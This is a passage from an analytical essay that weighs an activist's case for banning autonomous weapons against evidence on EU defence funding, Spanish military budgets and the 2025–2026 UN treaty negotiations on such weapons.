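But another soldier might shoot the same child out of fear. Font gives no figures for either kind of case, so she doesn't show whether emotions save more people than they kill. Her 2014 essay also contains evidence for the other side. It describes the abuse at Abu Ghraib and the Croatian army's August 1995 offensive in the Serb-held Krajina region, where the attackers' capacity for compassion did not stop them from carrying out summary executions and burning villages.

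A programmer could also program the weapon not to fire at children. If its sensors could recognise them reliably, which Taddeo's comment gives reason to doubt, it would follow that rule more consistently than a frightened soldier. But the soldier in Font's example recognises that he may lawfully kill and decides that he should not. That is harder than following a rule, and nobody could list in advance all the situations that call for such a decision. The example is a better defence of this discretion than of emotion.

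A drone operator thousands of kilometres away could spare the child but could not capture anyone, and if Font is right about distance, would feel less compassion than a soldier on the spot. But the operator is in no danger and can wait. An army can therefore reduce killings out of panic by using remotely piloted machines, while still leaving a person to decide whether to fire. This is a better reason than any Font gives for treating drones and autonomous weapons differently.

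Font remarks that robots would commit atrocities only if programmed to do so, but a government could program them to carry out a massacre that some soldiers might refuse to commit. She doubts that an autonomous weapon could tell a lawful order from an unlawful one, but mentions this only briefly. It deserves more space than compassion, because even if machines committed fewer crimes than soldiers on average, they would behave well only as long as the people who controlled them wanted them to.

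### Fallible humans

While defending emotion, Font concedes that humans are fallible, which she calls the essence of humanity, and that these machines are not, since people program them to carry out attacks. This concession contradicts her account of the technology in the same article, where she treats error as built into the weapons.

She may mean that a machine does not hesitate or disobey once it has its mission, even if it picks the wrong target. But she does not say so, and an opponent could quote the sentence as an admission that machines are more accurate. She does not need to concede this, because if the errors are built in, both soldiers and machines make mistakes. It is then useful to compare how often each does so, how bad the results are and whether anyone can stop them in time.

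Praising human fallibility does not help her argument either, because a civilian killed by mistake is no better off if a human made the mistake. Font had put the idea more carefully at the end of her 2014 essay, where she valued the freedom to decide, even wrongly. That version does not require machines to be infallible, but it would be hard to defend to the family of someone a frightened soldier shot but a machine would have spared.

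## Public money for military AI and the campaign for a ban treaty

Font thinks autonomous weapons remain legal because the countries that can make them expect to gain. In her interview with Xarxanet, she said that whoever develops the new AI prototypes will dominate the economy and make other countries dependent. On this account, industrialised states fund the research and then resist limits on what it produces.

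Governments that oppose new rules partly confirm Font's explanation. According to Escriña, the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea argue that further prohibitions would hold back innovation and weaken their strategic advantages. But a government that fears a rival's drones would resist limits even if its own drones lost money. The economic half of Font's explanation is weaker than the military half, since a country can lead in AI without selling weapons, and her own example of a neural network, machine translation, is a civilian product.

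### The two European funding lines

Font told Xarxanet that the European Union's budget now has a chapter for defence for the first time. One line subsidises governments' arms purchases, and the other helps companies develop military technology. She did not name the programmes, but the first resembles EDIRPA, a 2023 scheme with about €300 million to encourage member states to buy weapons together. The second is the European Defence Fund, the EU programme for military research and development.

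Regulation 2021/697 created the fund and gave it €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development. The European Commission publishes a yearly list of topics, and groups of companies and institutes from at least three countries compete for the grants. Font is therefore right that the EU lists the military research it wants and then subsidises it. But AI is only one of many subjects, so only part of the fund goes to military AI. The original budget averages about €1.1 billion a year for the whole EU, roughly 3% of what Font says Spain alone spent on defence in 2025, so most European public money for military AI probably comes from national budgets.

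The regulation also bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack in strikes against humans. Font did not mention this restriction in the interview. Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person understands and decides on each use of force, rather than merely switching a system on.

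The exclusion still permits a good deal. It does not cover a weapon that attacks only objects, such as the radar-hunting Harpy. The word "possibility" might also allow funding for a weapon like the Harop, which its users can switch between operator-controlled and autonomous modes. A company could develop target recognition for a supervised drone with EU money and later use the same software in an unsupervised one. The regulation also exempts early-warning systems and countermeasures, and it does not restrict what member states buy or develop with their own money.

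Arms-producing governments accepted a limit on their own subsidies, which is unexpected given Font's account of their interests. But the limit is narrow enough to cost their companies little, as her account would imply.

### Spain and European rearmament

In June 2026 Font told Ara Balears that Spain's defence budget had stood at €14 billion since 2023 because the government kept extending the old budget. She said the government had spent €33 billion by the end of 2025 by modifying budget credits. The €33 billion figure matches the total in the government's April 2025 plan, about €33.1 billion or 2% of GDP. That plan used NATO's definition, which includes military spending by other ministries. If Font took her figure from the plan, part of the €19 billion difference comes from that broader definition.

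Both figures cover all defence spending, including wages, ships and fuel. Neither shows how much Spain spends on AI, and Font did not claim otherwise. She complained about secrecy. The Official Secrets Act covers arms exports, and a decree keeps the defence ministry's contracts with Israel off the public procurement platform. Anyone estimating Spain's spending on military AI would face similar obstacles.

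Font added that Spain would have to spend €80 billion a year to reach 3.5% of GDP by 2035, and €114 billion to reach 5%. Her arithmetic is sound, since both sums imply an economy of about €2.28 trillion, which Spain would reach with growth of a little over 3% a year, including inflation. She attributed the 3.5% target to the EU, but NATO set both targets in 2025, and the 3.5% for core defence is part of the 5%. Spain's government has said it can meet its military commitments with 2.1%, so the €80 billion is not a Spanish spending plan.

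She also said that the EU would spend €800 billion on rearmament in addition to national defence budgets. In the Commission's 2025 plan, only €150 billion of this was EU lending. The other €650 billion was an estimate of what member states might spend if the EU relaxed its deficit rules.

Font also called the plan wasteful, because 27 armies would each prepare for the same war and most of the money would go to American suppliers. This criticism is in tension with her opposition to EU military research, because the European Defence Fund exists largely to make countries develop weapons jointly and buy them from European companies. A reader who accepts her point about waste might therefore want a larger fund. Her other objection, that the money would come from pensions, health care and education, would apply even if the programme were efficient.

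### Campaigning in Spain

As part of Stop Killer Robots, the Centre Delàs joins international debates and tries to get Spaniards to take a position on autonomous weapons. Font told Xarxanet that the centre campaigns in universities, especially in law and computer engineering faculties, and sometimes holds sessions with members of the parliamentary defence committee. It also tries to stay in contact with the Spanish ambassador responsible for the subject, so that the government knows some of its citizens object.

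Font believes that opinion polls move governments, and that a government has no reason to oppose these weapons if its population does not. She thinks most people are unaware of the problem and that fascination with technology makes it harder to discuss, particularly among the young. She expects little to change until something scandalises people.

Recent polls suggest that people already agree with Font when asked. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites a survey published that October by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. It found that 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. In September 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring the Geneva draft ready for negotiation. Britain did not, as Moyes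 (2025) complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A government can apparently ignore an opinion that almost everyone holds if few people vote on it. Font is right to look for mobilisation, but polls alone have less influence than she suggests.

Spain was among the 42 states. In a speech in Geneva that February, its foreign minister had said that Spain participated actively in the expert group on autonomous weapons and would host a summit on responsible military AI (Spanish Foreign Ministry, *Intervención Sr. Ministro Segmento Alto Nivel Conferencia de Desarme*, 2025). He wanted to benefit from the technology while dealing with its risks. He supported the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions but did not call for one banning autonomous weapons. Spain also spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March 2026, according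 to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots.

Spain's government was therefore closer to Font than her remarks about Western countries imply, although it wanted negotiated limits and she wants prohibition. It is hard to say whether the Centre Delàs influenced this, because fifteen other NATO members signed the same statement and Spain might have signed without the centre's campaigning. Font complained in the Ara Balears interview that the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, demobilises people because he already says what many of them think, and this may apply here too.

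### The negotiations in 2026

On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed an appeal they had made three years earlier. They warned that the world was dangerously close to a "moral red line" beyond which machines would select people as targets, Radiocable reported in *La ONU urge regular las armas autónomas* (2026). They asked states to agree in November to negotiate binding prohibitions and restrictions.

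Their request was narrower than Font's, because the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In an advocacy paper that month, the ICRC also argued to developers that clear rules would save them expensive redesigns and reduce their legal risks. If companies accept that argument, some of the economic interests Font describes could favour a treaty.

The Geneva expert group ended its work on 5 September with a preliminary agreement on a text defining autonomous weapons. Ensegundos.do's *Casi 130 países acuerdan cómo definir las armas autónomas* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described it as a first step before possible treaty negotiations. An agreed definition would help settle borderline cases such as sentry guns. But Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, judged that the UN had defined the weapons but weakened control over them, and Løvold called the group's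 report heavily watered down.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a new protocol to the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks take place. Løvold (2026) noted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposal contained no specific prohibitions but would build on the September text. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an "instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

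The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By the 19th, 98 countries had expressed support for a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026), an EFE report. But the conference works by consensus, and Løvold describes how the text was scaled back as supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States. A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol became one for a "framework protocol", and later for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

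The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be binding. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press described the outcome similarly in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". She wanted countries to start work the following Monday on as strong an instrument as possible, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a longer version of the same report.

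The numbers that campaigners and reporters cite refer to different commitments:

| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the Geneva draft | Moyes |
| September 2026 | 76 | Negotiations based on the Geneva draft | Automated Decision Research |
| September 2026 | 130 | A binding instrument in general, counting all statements recorded to date | Automated Decision Research |
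| October 2026 | 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, binding or not | Løvold |
| November 2026 | 98 | A treaty, at the review conference | ABC Color |

The largest number is for one of the vaguest commitments. The 76 states had also endorsed versions of the draft from before the final September session, which weakened it.

### Whether producers oppose all limits

In the Xarxanet interview, Font said none of the industrialised countries developing these technologies favours limiting them. She named the United States, all Western countries, Israel, Iran, Turkey, Russia and China.

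She is plainly right about some of these countries. Russia has argued that there are "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, which groups Israel and the United States with Russia. All three voted against the October resolution.

But her claim about Western countries was already too broad when she made it. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, all of which have substantial arms industries, later signed the 42-state statement. The draft they endorsed would require "appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. It would not ban weapons that target people, which Moyes regards as a serious omission, but it would limit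 what these countries' companies could sell.

A narrower version of Font's claim is better supported. The heaviest investors in autonomous weapons seem more reluctant than other industrialised states, as her account of interests would predict. Human Rights Watch has listed China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States as investing heavily in these weapons, and Australia and Turkey as investing too. None of the eight signed the 2025 statement.

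The positions of China, Iran and Turkey are less clear. None of them was among the five countries that voted against the October resolution, so each supported it, abstained or did not vote. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments rarely explain their positions in detail in public, which makes the debate falsely appear to be only a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one.

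Governments also risked little by supporting negotiations while Russia stood ready to block them. A government could please both its voters and its arms companies by backing talks it expected to fail. Talks without a veto would show which European producers really accept limits.

### A treaty without the producers

Font's strategy depends on countries that buy weapons but will never develop this technology. She hopes enough of them will use the UN's assemblies to pressure the producers, and she expects "intermediate" countries to matter more than the poorest. Her model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted at a UN conference where no country had a veto. It came into force in 2021. Beatrice Fihn led the international campaign for the treaty. She later founded Lex International, the group Løvold writes for, and now works on autonomous weapons.

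The obvious objection is that the nuclear treaty binds no country that has nuclear weapons. A ban without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would similarly leave out most of the armies likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. It could also put its members at a disadvantage. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

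Stop Killer Robots answered in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), written before the November conference, that states which still value international law should go ahead even if others refuse. It argued that a treaty would protect existing legal principles and the civilians who depend on them, and that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place.

The campaign also pointed to a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority agrees. The CCW has 128 members, so 65 would be enough, and 70 of the 76 states in the September count were members. But those states had endorsed negotiations on a particular text, mostly while hoping for consensus, and some might not want to break openly with Washington. Article 8 also provides for adopting protocols in the same manner as the convention,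 which states adopted by consensus, so opponents could revive the dispute about voting at the conference. Negotiating through the General Assembly, or in a separate process like the one that produced the landmine treaty, would avoid that problem.

The landmine treaty is a closer model for Font's own strategy than the nuclear treaty, because countries do not buy nuclear weapons on the open market but many buy drones. A ban on acquiring autonomous weapons would therefore take some customers away from the producers. The effect would be limited, because the main producers also sell to their own armies, and drones are cheap enough that countries that now buy them could start making their own.

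The campaign's reply is most convincing for Europe. If France, Germany and Spain joined a treaty that banned the development of certain weapons, they would have to stop funding those weapons, whatever Russia and the United States did. The treaty would apply to national budgets, which the European Defence Fund's rules do not cover and which provide much of the public money Font objects to.

The number of producers that joined would depend on how much the treaty prohibited. Font's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons would cover the Harpy and probably many missile defences, which European governments are unlikely to give up while they are rearming against Russia. They would be more likely to accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because EU governments have already agreed not to jointly fund the development of such weapons unless meaningful human control is possible.
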